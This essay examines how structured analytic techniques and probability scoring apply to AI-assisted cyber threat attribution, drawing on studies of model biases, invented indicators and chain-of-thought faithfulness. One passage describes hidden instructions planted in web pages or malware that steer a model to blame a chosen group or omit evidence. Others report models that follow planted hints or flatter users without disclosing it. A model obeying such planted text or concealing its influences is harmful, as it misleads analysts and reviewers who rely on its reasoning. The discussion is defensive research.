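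Another objection is that these experiments tested individuals, while Heuer and Pherson regard the techniques as a way for groups to work together. Artner and colleagues agree that this is a weakness and suggest comparing groups that use a technique with groups that do not. The evidence so far is limited. Dhami and colleagues describe one study in which nine groups of three students all used ACH. Confirmation bias persisted in every group and was strongest where members held similar beliefs, but without a comparison group there is no way to tell whether ACH reduced it. The objection is reasonable but untested, and it doesn't apply to a company where one analyst, or one model, fills in the table alone.

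Some defenders say the main purpose of the techniques is to make reasoning visible to others, not to improve accuracy. RAND's review gives this some support, since the reports that used techniques were generally clearer about their logic. But a matrix can only explain a conclusion that follows from it. In the tribe experiment, nine of the 25 ACH users reached conclusions that did not follow from their matrices. All 16 untrained analysts whose working the researchers could check reached the conclusion it implied.

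This is still the strongest of the three replies, because a reader who has the matrix can at least see the mismatch and ask about it. None of these experiments tested whether readers who receive a matrix find more errors than readers who receive only a report. Researchers should test this if transparency is the aim.

Mandel and colleagues also argue that agencies can use other methods in place of the techniques, starting with arithmetic. They are replying to intelligence professionals, who often tell them that the techniques may be imperfect but an agency can't just do nothing.

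### Making the probabilities add up

Suppose an analyst gives four hypotheses, exactly one of which must be true, probabilities of .60, .40, .30 and .20. These add up to 1.5, so they can't all be right. Mandel and colleagues correct such figures by replacing them with the closest set that adds up to one, a process called coherentization. Here the excess is .50, so each probability goes down by a quarter of that, or .125. If this made any figure negative, the process would set it to zero and spread the rest of the reduction over the others.

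The Brier score, which researchers used to test the models' forecasts on yes-or-no questions, can show whether this helps. For a single question with several hypotheses, one version adds up the squared errors:

Brier score = Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability of each hypothesis, and oᵢ is 1 for the true one and 0 for the others. Lower scores are still better, but they are on a different scale from scores for yes-or-no questions. If the first hypothesis is true, the calculation is as follows.

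| Hypothesis | Original probability | Corrected probability | Original squared error | Corrected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (true) | .60 | .475 | .1600 | .2756 |
| Second | .40 | .275 | .1600 | .0756 |
| Third | .30 | .175 | .0900 | .0306 |
| Fourth | .20 | .075 | .0400 | .0056 |
| Total | 1.50 | 1.000 | .4500 | .3875 |

The correction increases the error on the true hypothesis but reduces the other errors by more, so the score falls by .0625, from .45 to about .39. It would fall by the same amount if any of the other three hypotheses were true.

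The reason is geometrical. We can picture the sets of probabilities that add up to one as points on a floor, and the analyst's original figures as a point in the air above it. Four of the points on the floor are the possible truths, in which one hypothesis has a probability of 1 and the others have 0. The Brier score is the squared distance from the analyst's point to the actual truth. The correction moves the analyst's point straight down to the floor. By Pythagoras' theorem, this reduces its squared distance to every point on the floor by the square of its original height, here 4 × .125² = .0625.

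If the program has to set a figure to zero, the score falls by at least the square of the distance moved. The correction therefore never raises the score, whichever hypothesis is true, and nobody needs to know the answer to apply it.

Dividing each probability by the total is simpler and gives .40, .27, .20 and .13, but it doesn't have the same guarantee. If the first hypothesis is true, the score worsens from .45 to .49. In the tribe experiment, however, division would have worked slightly better than coherentization, with an average error of 13 points compared with 15, so coherentization isn't always the best method, despite its guarantee.

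The guarantee also depends on a complete list. Suppose an analyst gives four known groups .30, .20, .10 and .10, leaving .30 for the chance that someone else was responsible. The correction would add .075 to each group, as if the missing .30 were a mistake. If someone else was responsible, the score would rise from .15 to about .28. In attribution, the list should therefore always include "someone else", with its own probability.

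Even when the list of hypotheses is complete, the correction reduces every probability by the same amount, so a wrong hypothesis that ranked first stays first. It also cannot detect evidence that a model invented.

### Averaging several judgements

In the tribe experiment, coherentization reduced the average error from 23 points to 15, which is still worse than assigning every tribe a probability of 25%. When Mandel and colleagues then averaged the corrected probabilities of all 50 analysts, the error fell to 9 points, 61% below the original. Averaging more than three analysts brought no further significant improvement.

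The 61% reduction in error is less impressive than it sounds, because averaging reduced the error by a comparable amount when Mandel and colleagues used random numbers. The average of many random answers is close to 25% for each tribe, which happens to be fairly near the correct answer in this task. But the analysts' average was clearly more accurate than 25% for every tribe, and it came closer to the correct ranking of the tribes as the groups grew, which did not happen with random numbers. The analysts evidently knew something about which tribes were more likely, and averaging helped separate that knowledge from their individual mistakes.

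A small example shows what averaging can do for a model. Suppose a company runs the same model three times on the file from the attack on the shipping company, and gets these probabilities:

| | Group N | Group R imitating N | Criminals | Brier score if R did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | .80 | .15 | .05 | 1.37 |
| Second run | .50 | .40 | .10 | .62 |
| Third run | .35 | .60 | .05 | .29 |
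| Average of the three | .55 | .38 | .07 | .69 |

If R was responsible, the three runs have a mean score of .76, while their averaged probabilities score .69. The third run alone would have scored much better, but the company could not have known that in advance. Averaging protects it from acting on the first run alone.

The gain from averaging equals the amount by which the runs vary around their average. If fifty runs repeat the same misconception and all give N a probability of .80, their average is no more accurate than a single run.

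This is attractive for AI-generated assessments because of its low cost. To average three analysts' judgements, an agency has to pay three people to study the same file and keep them from influencing one another. A company can run a model thirty times on the same file, with the evidence in a different order each time, and have a short program correct and average the results.

Coherentization may correct less in a model's estimates than it did in people's. If the prompt asks for all the probabilities at once and tells the model to make them total 100%, there may be nothing to correct. Coherentization is more useful when separate agents judge separate hypotheses, or when one long draft includes judgements in several places. For instance, if a draft rates N "likely" on one page and R "likely" on another, the two probabilities total at least 110% on the American scale, and a program could detect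 that without analysing the case.

### Keeping score

The other part of the proposal is to record numerical judgements and compare them with what happens. An organisation that does this can learn which analysts, models or methods deserve more trust, and correct for their consistent errors. According to Mandel and colleagues, such records have shown that intelligence analysts' forecasts tend to be too cautious, and that moving them further from 50% can make them more accurate. A company should check that a model's forecasts are also too cautious before adjusting them in the same way.

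Training can help too. Karvetski and Mandel describe an earlier experiment in which Mandel asked analysts to judge the probabilities of two hypotheses and then choose the one they thought was correct. Only 53% always chose the hypothesis they had rated more probable. After brief training in Bayesian reasoning, 83% did.

There is less evidence that scoring and averaging improve real intelligence work. American agencies have run a classified prediction market, in which analysts trade on the outcomes of events and can see the group's current estimate. One comparison found its forecasts substantially more accurate than those in conventional reports. But Mandel (2019), who has long recommended such methods, advised readers to be somewhat sceptical that the market was more accurate and that combining many people's judgements was the reason.

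The biggest obstacle to scoring attributions is that a company seldom learns the correct answer. It could test its models on old cases where the attribution has strong official support, such as Olympic Destroyer, but if a model's training data covers the case, the model may simply reproduce the answer.

Forecasts in the same assessments are easier to score. If a draft gives a 70% chance that the group will attack another telephone company within 90 days, the company can check when that period ends, although it may miss an attack that nobody has discovered or reported. After a few hundred forecasts, it would have a reasonable idea of how far to trust the model's probabilities about what hackers will do next. It would still not know how often the model's attributions are wrong, since a forecast can come true whoever is behind the attacks.

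## Whether a model's errors are the errors the techniques target

Heuer designed his techniques to correct human errors, and the experiments with tribes and graffiti tested them on people. A company that uses them to check a language model assumes that the model makes similar errors. Recent experiments suggest that models share some human biases, though not all. Studies of models working on threat reports have also found errors that Heuer had little reason to plan for, such as fabricated evidence.

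### Confirmation bias

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Someone who suspected "even numbers going up by two" might propose 8, 10, 12 and hear that it fitted. But the rule was only that the numbers increased. Proposing 1, 2, 3 would have revealed the mistake, because that set broke the suspected rule and still fitted the real one.

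In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models puzzles of this kind, with 45 turns to find each rule. They calculated the ratio of tests that went against a model's current guess to tests that agreed with it. In Wason's experiment, this ratio was 1.79 for people whose first answer was right and 0.24 for people whose first answer was wrong.

They also tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. "Think in opposites" means the model should reverse one property of its last test. "Dual goal" means it should look for two rules, one for the sets that fit and one for the sets that don't. The averages below come from the results for each model. Some models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and others answered directly.

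| Instruction | Reasoning first: rules found | Reasoning first: ratio | Answering directly: rules found | Answering directly: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 0.30 | 19% | 0.44 |
| Think in opposites | 55% | 0.46 | 25% | 0.50 |
| Dual goal | 57% | 0.65 | 13% | 0.46 |

Without an instruction, the reasoning models ran about three opposing tests for every ten confirming ones. Both instructions helped them considerably, but the dual goal made the other models worse. The strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained the least of the reasoning models, rising from 73% to 78%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may have less to gain.

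This bias matters most when an agent chooses what to look up. An agent that suspects Lazarus might search for more Lazarus tools that resemble the malware, when it could learn more by looking for something Lazarus never does, such as using "123" as a password. ACH should help, because in its second step the analyst works out what they would expect to see under each hypothesis. A key assumptions check would probably miss the problem, because every assumption can be true even if the agent has searched only for evidence that supports its suspicion. Devil's advocacy helps only if the advocate can collect new evidence, because a one-sided file contains little they can use to argue against the conclusion.

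*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) reports contrary evidence. Kraishan gave seven models 30 business decisions, five for each of six biases. Each decision had a neutral version and a version with a feature that biases people, and Kraishan ran each version ten times. In the confirmation bias decisions, all seven models moved in the opposite direction from people. With only five decisions the result was not statistically significant, but it suggests that a model can search in a one-sided way and still lean against a belief presented to it. A standing instruction to argue against the favoured view could then push some models too far against it.

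### Anchoring

Anchoring occurs when a number pulls a later estimate toward it. Of Kraishan's six biases, it was the only one that ran in the same direction as in humans, and it did so in every model. The anchor moved answers by an average of 16% of the length of the answer scale, and by 11% to 20% depending on the model. The models included GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Extra reasoning did not reduce the effect. Telling the models to restate every number in the question before answering reduced it in all five anchoring decisions, but by less than a tenth on average, and the reduction narrowly missed statistical significance.

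Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested newer models on factual questions. Each question came with a number 1.5 times too high or 1.5 times too low, and the prompt said that a random number generator had produced it. Jhang measured the pull as follows:

Anchoring index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] ÷ [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

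ln is the natural logarithm. The index is 0 if the anchor has no effect on the model's estimate and 1 if the estimate moves fully with the anchor. If the true answer is 100, the anchors are 150 and about 67, and a model that estimates 110 with the high anchor and 90 with the low one has an index of about .25.

Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025, scored .95, so its answers more or less followed the random number. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored .04, and the averages for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were also small. GPT-6.1 Sol could already answer too many of the questions for its result to mean much. Sonnet 5.5 passed Jhang's check for this, so its result is better evidence that newer models can ignore an obviously irrelevant number.

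Remedies work unevenly. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, Qwen3-8B's index fell to .34 but gpt-oss-120b's rose to .20. Jhang also cites a 2026 study in which stronger GPT models stayed anchored even when told to ignore the number. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) simulated price negotiations and found that a warning about the seller's tactic reduced but did not eliminate the tactic's effect on the buyer. Reasoning models resisted better once warned, which is hard to reconcile with Kraishan's finding about extra reasoning, though the tasks and models differed. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) also found that the strength of anchoring varied substantially among six open models, so a company would have to test the model it uses.

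The anchor in a threat report is usually relevant information, such as "the vendor is 90% confident that it was Group N", rather than something random. A model should give it some weight but may give it too much. ACH would probably miss this error because the vendor's figure is still in the prompt while the model rates every cell. It is safer to withhold the figure until the model has given its own estimate, as a careful reviewer writes down their own probabilities before reading a draft.

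The models in Jhang's study also hardly showed the human tendency to neglect base rates, or how common something is to begin with. People often do this, as most of the ACH users did with the sizes of the tribes. Jhang gave models a base rate of 1%, 10% or 30% and the accuracy of a test, and asked for the probability after a positive result. All the models, even Qwen3-8B, came so close to the correct answers that Jhang dropped the planned statistical tests. The questions supplied the figures, which a case file rarely does. Still, a model that already uses base rates correctly could get worse if a company makes it follow ACH, which has no step for them.

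### Order effects

Early information can also shape how an analyst interprets later information. Kraishan and Jhang did not test this. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) summarises earlier findings that models acting as judges are biased by an answer's position, which is why Zhong and colleagues showed their judge each pair of answers in both orders. But comparing two answers is a much smaller task than reading 60 documents about an intrusion, so these findings are only weak evidence of what happens in an investigation.

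A company can measure how much the order of evidence affects the model's answers on its own cases. It might run the model ten times with the vendor's report at the start of the file and ten times with it at the end. If the model gives Group N an average probability of 75% in the first ten runs and 60% in the others, and runs with the same order differ by much less than 15 points, the order explains most of the gap. Averaging the results of runs with the evidence shuffled would then even out the effect of order.

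ACH is unlikely to catch an order effect, because the matrix records how the model rated each item but not what it had read beforehand. In Whitesmith's experiment, ACH did not reduce order effects in people either.

### Invented and mislabelled evidence

Human analysts misread evidence but rarely make up a file fingerprint, whereas models sometimes do something close to that. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), developed at Microsoft, tested models on tasks drawn from the daily work of the company's threat analysts. One task was to extract technical indicators, such as malicious addresses and file fingerprints, from articles that experts had annotated. Another was to match the attackers' behaviour to entries in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques.

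| | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted indicators that were wrong | 18% | 15% |
| Listed attack techniques that were wrong | 72% | 65% |
| Correct attack techniques that the model missed | 77% | 82% |

These OpenAI models were already old when the results appeared in March 2026, and current models probably make far fewer such errors. GPT-4o's error rate on attack techniques rose to 76% after further training on Microsoft's own security data.

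The errors are hard to spot. In one, a model took a commit ID, which identifies a saved version of a program's source code, from an article and reported it as the fingerprint of a malicious file. Both are long strings of letters and digits that can look exactly alike. A program that checks whether each indicator appears in the article would have missed the error, because the commit ID does appear there. Looking it up in a malware database such as VirusTotal would have raised doubts, and Chen and colleagues built similar lookups into their own system.

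The models also explained how an attack had happened better than who was behind it. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4o's accuracy averaged 3.5 for causes and 1.5 for descriptions of the attackers. o3-mini scored 4.6 and 3.7. A model did the scoring, after experts had refined its instructions until it agreed with them more than 95% of the time. (o3-mini's scores for attackers are almost identical to those of the retrained GPT-4o on all six criteria, so one set may be a copying error.)

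With most of the techniques, analysts accept the evidence as given. Analysts using ACH will catch invented evidence only if they check its source in step six. A devil's advocate is more likely to dispute what a fingerprint means than whether it exists. Source grading can make the problem worse, because if a model attributes an invented detail to a reliable vendor's report, the detail gets the vendor's good grade. A key assumptions check would catch the error if the list of assumptions included "the source really contains this", but human analysts seldom have a reason to write that down.

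### Agreement with the user

Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people like answers that agree with them. According to *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, models trained this way often side with a user's belief even when it is false, because the training rewards agreement over accuracy. This resembles confirmation bias, except that the belief comes from the user. If one analyst writes "We think Group N did this" and a colleague writes "We think it was Group R", the model could give them different assessments from the same file.

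A related result in Jhang's experiments suggests why this is hard to prevent. When a prompt described one of two options as the current arrangement, assigned at random, the models' answers mostly changed little. When it said that an independent adviser had studied the case and recommended an option, every model's answer shifted by more than five percentage points. Giving weight to an informed adviser is reasonable, but an analyst who mentions a suspicion may sound like one, and the model cannot distinguish an analyst who has seen intercepted messages from one who has a hunch.

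ACH is a weak defence against a model that leans towards blaming N, because the model can skew many cells slightly towards that conclusion and a reviewer could defend each rating individually. Devil's advocacy also has limited use. A model will argue against N's guilt if the analyst asks, but it would do so just as readily if N were guilty, so its objections alone are not evidence that N is innocent. They help only if they point to evidence that the analyst can check.

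The analyst can prevent much of the problem by not telling the model whom they suspect. The company can test how serious the problem is by running the same file with N named as the suspect, with R named, and with nobody named. If the model gives a suspect a higher probability when that suspect is named, it is repeating the analyst's opinion.

### Misleading links, conflicting reports and new attacks

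*Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025, revised February 2026) is the broadest survey of errors in this field. It tested 15 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and several specialised for security, on tasks ranging from interpreting suspicious activity to recommending a fix. Several models then sorted the failures by type, and people settled the cases where the models disagreed or changed their answers. The failures fell into three broad groups.

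Spurious correlation means treating things that appear together as if one explained the other. One of Meng and colleagues' examples is taking Mimikatz, the free tool from the Olympic Destroyer case, as evidence that a particular group was behind an attack. In another, a Microsoft bulletin listed many software flaws, a threat report mentioned one of them, and GPT-5 concluded that attackers had used them all in the same campaign.

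Contradictory knowledge covers failures caused by sources that disagree. In 2023, criminals stole data from many organisations through MOVEit, a file-transfer program. The attack was first misattributed to a group called Silence because of malware named Truebot, but later evidence pointed only to the Cl0p group. A model that retrieves old and new reports together may repeat the misattribution.

The third group is constrained generalisation, which means the model does badly on anything unlike its training data, such as a new kind of attack or a region that few reports cover.

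Meng and colleagues tried two kinds of fix together. One improved the material given to the model, for instance by adding dates, removing near-duplicates and grouping passages by source. The other added reasoning rules, such as checking whether the conclusion would change if the victim were in another industry. The table shows the share of cases with each error. The "before" figures cover all 15 models, so the comparison is approximate.

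| Error | Before | After, general models | After, security models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating a background detail as a cause | 15.7% | 3.1% | 4.6% |
| Confusion between old and new reports | 14.0% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Confusion between conflicting reports | 22.3% | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| Bias from a narrow range of training data | 21.8% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Failure on patterns absent from training | 23.1% | 7.9% | 11.3% |

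In general models, better source material alone reduced errors involving outdated reports from 17.5% to about 4%, while the reasoning rules alone reduced them to about 10%. The rules were more effective for background details. Even after the fixes, the two kinds of error that come from gaps in the training data remained the most common. Meng and colleagues defined the errors, designed the fixes and judged the results, so an independent test would be useful.

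ACH is well suited to catching spurious correlations. Asking whether every suspect might use Mimikatz exposes the mistake, and ACH clearly improved the recognition of useful clues in the tribe experiment. However, an analyst who removes every common tool from the matrix could discard useful evidence. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025), which looks for behaviour specific to one hacking group, notes that some groups may be recognisable only by a combination of common behaviours.

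When reports conflict, dates and source grades help more than ACH. If an ACH matrix gives one row to an early report that names Silence and another to a later report that names Cl0p, both look like current opinions. ODNI's standards require analysts to explain any change from an earlier judgement, which would at least make someone check which report came first.

Unfamiliar attacks are harder to attribute, because a model that proposes the hypotheses can easily list only groups it already knows. Even a careful analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) would then lead to the wrong group. A key assumptions check can catch this error if the listed assumptions include "someone has already named this group". Adding a "someone else" column to the ACH matrix can also catch it.

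### Answers from memory

A model can also ignore the evidence and repeat what it learned in training, as in Dimyanoglu's report on Taiwan. In a benchmark, this can look like skill. GPT-5 linked activity to the right group in 89% of Meng and colleagues' cases, but many benchmark cases come from public sources, so some of the answers may have been in its training data. None of Heuer's steps would reveal such recall, because every cell of the matrix can be correct even if the model started from the answer and produced ratings to fit it.

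Meng and colleagues' other remedy is more like a key assumptions check, and a program can run it on every draft. It changes details that should not matter, such as the date of the report or the victim's industry, and checks whether the answer stays the same. If a different date changes the answer from "Group N" to "unknown", the evidence in the file did not determine the answer.

The program could also change details that should matter. If it replaces N's distinctive code with R's throughout the file and the model's answer is still N, that answer is probably memorised. Changing only the date would not reveal this, since a memorised answer can also stay the same.

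### How far vendors' reports overlap

Models often treat agreement among vendors as confirmation. *CTIFoundry* (2026), a system that prepares threat reports for AI agents, includes written instructions that a claim backed by several vendors is stronger than one from a single source. This is true if the vendors made their discoveries independently. Otherwise their agreement is circular reporting, which was enough to turn "likely" into "very likely" in the shipping case.

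The danger may be smaller than many analysts assume. In *The CTI Echo Chamber*, Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the suspected groups, victims and technical details from 13,308 reports published over two decades. They found that vendors typically overlap little because they concentrate on different regions and industries. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of two leading paid services, which overlapped by 2.5% to 4% on the hacking groups they tracked.

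Low overlap also makes genuine confirmation scarce. When two vendors publish the same unusual detail, copying is a fairly plausible explanation, since they so seldom find the same things separately. The averages are also a poor guide to famous attacks, which every vendor writes about and which are the most likely to appear in models' training data. If a company subscribes to a vendor that mostly watches one region, the material its model receives will mostly cover suspects from that region.

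ACH and devil's advocacy would miss a copied report, because neither involves checking where a report's information came from. Source grading catches it if someone traces each claim to its origin. That is tedious for a person but well suited to a program that can follow the links between reports. Researchers are also developing ways to observe the copying directly. In *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026) put uniquely marked network addresses into program files and watched for those addresses as the files passed through the security industry.

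### False reports and hidden instructions

Heuer foresaw deception, and in step six of ACH the analyst considers whether an adversary could have planted the evidence. Planting it now takes less effort, because anyone can have a model write a convincing report about an attack that never happened, then publish it where another model will retrieve it.

In 2025, Janku, Xiao and Caris's *An Educational and Validation Tool for Cyber Threat Intelligence* tested VeraCTI, a program for detecting false threat reports. VeraCTI looks up a report's technical indicators in outside databases, searches for other articles that support or contradict it, and has a language model estimate how likely the report is to be false. The test used 50 genuine reports, 50 invented by models, and 50 genuine ones with important details altered. VeraCTI correctly classified 96% of the invented reports but only 78% of the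 altered ones.

It also wrongly flagged 12% of the genuine reports as doubtful. Some of these described new threats that few other sites had covered, so there was little to confirm them. An attacker could exploit both weaknesses by changing one important detail in a true report, such as the culprit's name, because the databases would still confirm the rest. Comparing the altered copy with the original publication would expose the change more reliably than judging whether the copy sounds right.

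False flags in the attack itself are another problem. Meng and colleagues scored models' ability to detect them on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding false flags without raising false alarms. GPT-5 scored .68, Claude Sonnet 4 scored .50 and Gemini 2.5 scored .49. Changing incidental details and checking whether the answer stayed the same raised these scores to .77, .61 and .60. The improvement is substantial, but a model that scores .60 still makes many mistakes, and a mistake can mean accusing the country that the attackers wanted to frame. ACH can help if "someone imitating N" is among the hypotheses, as it had to be in the Olympic case.

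The techniques offer almost no protection against hidden instructions. An attacker can place text in a web page or malware file instructing any model that reads it to name a certain group or leave out certain evidence. The model receives this instruction and the analyst's request as parts of one text, and may follow both. ACH does not test for such an instruction, which can affect how the model fills in the matrix. If the model follows the instruction, it may not mention it, and a reviewer who plays devil's advocate or checks key assumptions starting from the draft would have no reason to suspect it.

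A human analyst would record such a sentence as evidence that someone was trying to mislead investigators. To get the same benefit from a model, a developer can have one component read the untrusted material and pass only specific fields, such as addresses and dates, to the component that makes the judgement. Those fields can still contain false information, but they leave much less room for an instruction. A person should also look at the original files whenever the assessment names a government.

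## Whether the written analysis shows what produced the conclusion

Hidden instructions and more ordinary influences can both change a model's conclusion without appearing anywhere in its matrix. This is a problem for a method that relies on people reading the reasoning.

In the preface to their handbook of techniques, reproduced in *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021), Heuer and Pherson write that structured analysis "externalizes" an analyst's thinking so that others can share it, build on it and criticise it. This assumes that the written analysis roughly matches the analyst's thinking. If an analyst blames Group N because of some shared code, and the matrix shows this, a colleague who disputes the rating given to that code is disputing the real reason for the conclusion. If the colleague is right, the conclusion should change.

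That may not hold for a model. Each word a model writes depends on all the text before it, so a matrix written before the conclusion can influence it. But the model may already strongly favor Group N when it starts the first row, and then produce ratings to match. Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. They usually test this by changing something the model reads and comparing the results.

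### Planted hints

In the most common test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

Researchers at Anthropic did this in 2025 with six kinds of hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful explanations were longer than the faithful ones, so a long explanation is not evidence of faithfulness. Young also describes an experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model that identified the right culprit because of an analyst's remark might therefore be especially unlikely to mention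 the remark.

Young repeated the Anthropic test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate was 53.9% for hints that played on a model's tendency to agree with the user. These hints most resemble an analyst writing "We think Group N did this."

Many models write "thinking" text before the answer, and Young's keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorted 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the model. The model mentioned the hint only in its thinking text in 55.4% of these cases, only in its answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. An ACH matrix is normally part of the answer, so a company that keeps the matrix but discards the thinking text loses the better record of what influenced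 the conclusion.

These percentages depend a good deal on how cases are classified. Young cites earlier work in which three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant results for threat analysis in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*. They gave 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6, hints about what the user would like to hear. For example, a model might learn that the user is conservative and then be asked about a county vote on resettling refugees. The hints appeared in either the user's message or a software tool's output, as either a plain summary or raw emails and notes from which the model had to infer the preference.

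Gema and colleagues counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer, among answers that did follow the preference. All 15 models recorded it less often when the information came through a tool, and less often when it came as raw material. The gap between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The share of all cases in which a model follows the preference without recording it is:

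Unrecorded influence = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that record it)

If half of the answers follow the preference and 30% of those record it, the unrecorded share is .50 × .70, or 35%.

Most of the evidence in a threat investigation reaches a model through tools and as raw files. If the case file contains an email in which the victim's security manager blames Group N, the model may favour N as a result. Its analysis is less likely to disclose this influence than if the analyst had typed the same opinion into the prompt. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap in disclosure for seven of the 15 models, but sometimes only because they disclosed less about the user's message.

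*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than a sham, and found that a hint could still influence the answer through reasoning that never mentioned it. This is a fair criticism of the hint tests, but it doesn't help reviewers much, because they can't question an influence that isn't written down.

### Answers settled in advance

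In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) recorded the internal activity of five small models just before each began to reason, then tried to predict the model's final answer from that activity alone. They measured success as the chance that their predictor would score a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case, so .50 is no better than guessing.

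| Type of question | Success of the prediction |
|---|---|
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | .99–1.00 |
| Is this behaviour socially acceptable? | .99–1.00 |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | .81–.96 |
| Does this conclusion follow logically? | .69–.88 |

Cox and colleagues then pushed a model's internal activity towards the opposite answer while it was writing. The answer often flipped, and the reasoning sometimes changed to match. One model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player to justify its new answer. The equivalent in a cyber attribution would be a matrix with a row of invented evidence.

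On other tasks, models evidently work towards the answer as they write. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) gave maths problems to two sizes of Qwen 2.5 model that Cox and colleagues had also tested. When the researchers stopped the models after the first step, the models had the right answer to fewer than 5% of the problems they solved when allowed to finish.

Similar models can therefore reason to an answer on one task and rationalise an answer on another. Attribution probably involves both, since recognising a famous group's malware is somewhat like spotting an anachronism, while combining a dozen weak clues is more like arithmetic. If so, a matrix reveals least about the model's reasons when the suspect is well known.

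The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this to better pretraining. However, *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models and found that they tended to write out their reasoning even when they didn't need to, unless told to conceal it. A reviewer therefore still has good reason to read the written analysis, but it may be incomplete.

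### People rationalise too

A defender of the techniques can reply that people's written analyses don't reliably show what produced their conclusions either. In the tribe experiment, some ACH users' conclusions did not follow from their own matrices, so something else must have produced them. Agencies don't discard an analyst's report because the analyst may have reached the conclusion before doing the analysis. A reviewer can still check the matrix's claims about the case, such as a claim that someone forged the metadata, regardless of what produced those claims.

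This reply is good but incomplete. A reviewer can reject a false row, dispute a rating or add a missing hypothesis without knowing how the model works. If every row is correct and complete, and the conclusion follows from the rows, the reviewer can adopt the conclusion as their own judgement, and the model's reasons no longer matter.

Reviewers seldom have time to check everything, so they trust the model's judgement on whatever they don't check. They also rely on the model to choose which evidence goes in the matrix, which can be accurate in every cell and still omit the item that would have cleared the suspect.

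The model's reasons for blaming N also affect how well it will do on later cases. If it relied on the code, it should do reasonably well on other cases with distinctive code, but if it blamed N because N is often in the news, it will blame N again. Both kinds of model could produce the same matrix today, so the company could not tell which one it has by checking every cell.

### Deleting a row and running the model again

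A company can check whether the forged metadata affected a model's conclusion by deleting it from the case file, starting the model afresh and comparing the two conclusions. The same check doesn't work on an analyst who has seen the metadata, because the analyst can't forget it.

In the shipping case, the full evidence gives N a probability of 23%. The table shows what several changes should do.

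| Change to the case file | N's probability should become |
|---|---|
| Delete the forged metadata | 77% |
| Delete the code overlap | 15% |
| Delete the vendor's report | 21% |
| Delete all three | 50% |
| Replace the vendor's name with that of an equally reliable vendor | 23% |
| Put the evidence in reverse order | 23% |
| Delete a sentence that has no bearing on the culprit | 23% |

The last change is a control, to show how much the answer changes when nothing important is altered. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) uses the same design, comparing the removal of the most influential post from a set with the removal of a random one.

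A model's answers vary from run to run, so a single rerun proves little. Suppose N's probability varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With ten runs of each version, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is:

√(10²/10 + 10²/10) ≈ 4.5 points

A jump from 23% to 77% would be obvious. Deleting the vendor's report, however, should lower N only from 23.4% to 20.5%, and the company would need roughly 200 runs of each version to detect that change reliably. It therefore makes sense to begin with the rows that should matter most.

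The tester has to delete the finding everywhere, including from summaries and any raw file where the model could find it again. Asking the model which rows mattered is no substitute for this test. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) asked models whether deleting a particular word would change their output, and their answers contradicted the results of deleting it.

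A real case has no calculated probability like the 77%. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, note that this kind of test needs a known right answer for the edited version, which tasks in ordinary language generally lack. Before running the model again, the reviewer should therefore write down which way and roughly how far the probability should move. Otherwise the reviewer can too easily justify whatever result comes out.

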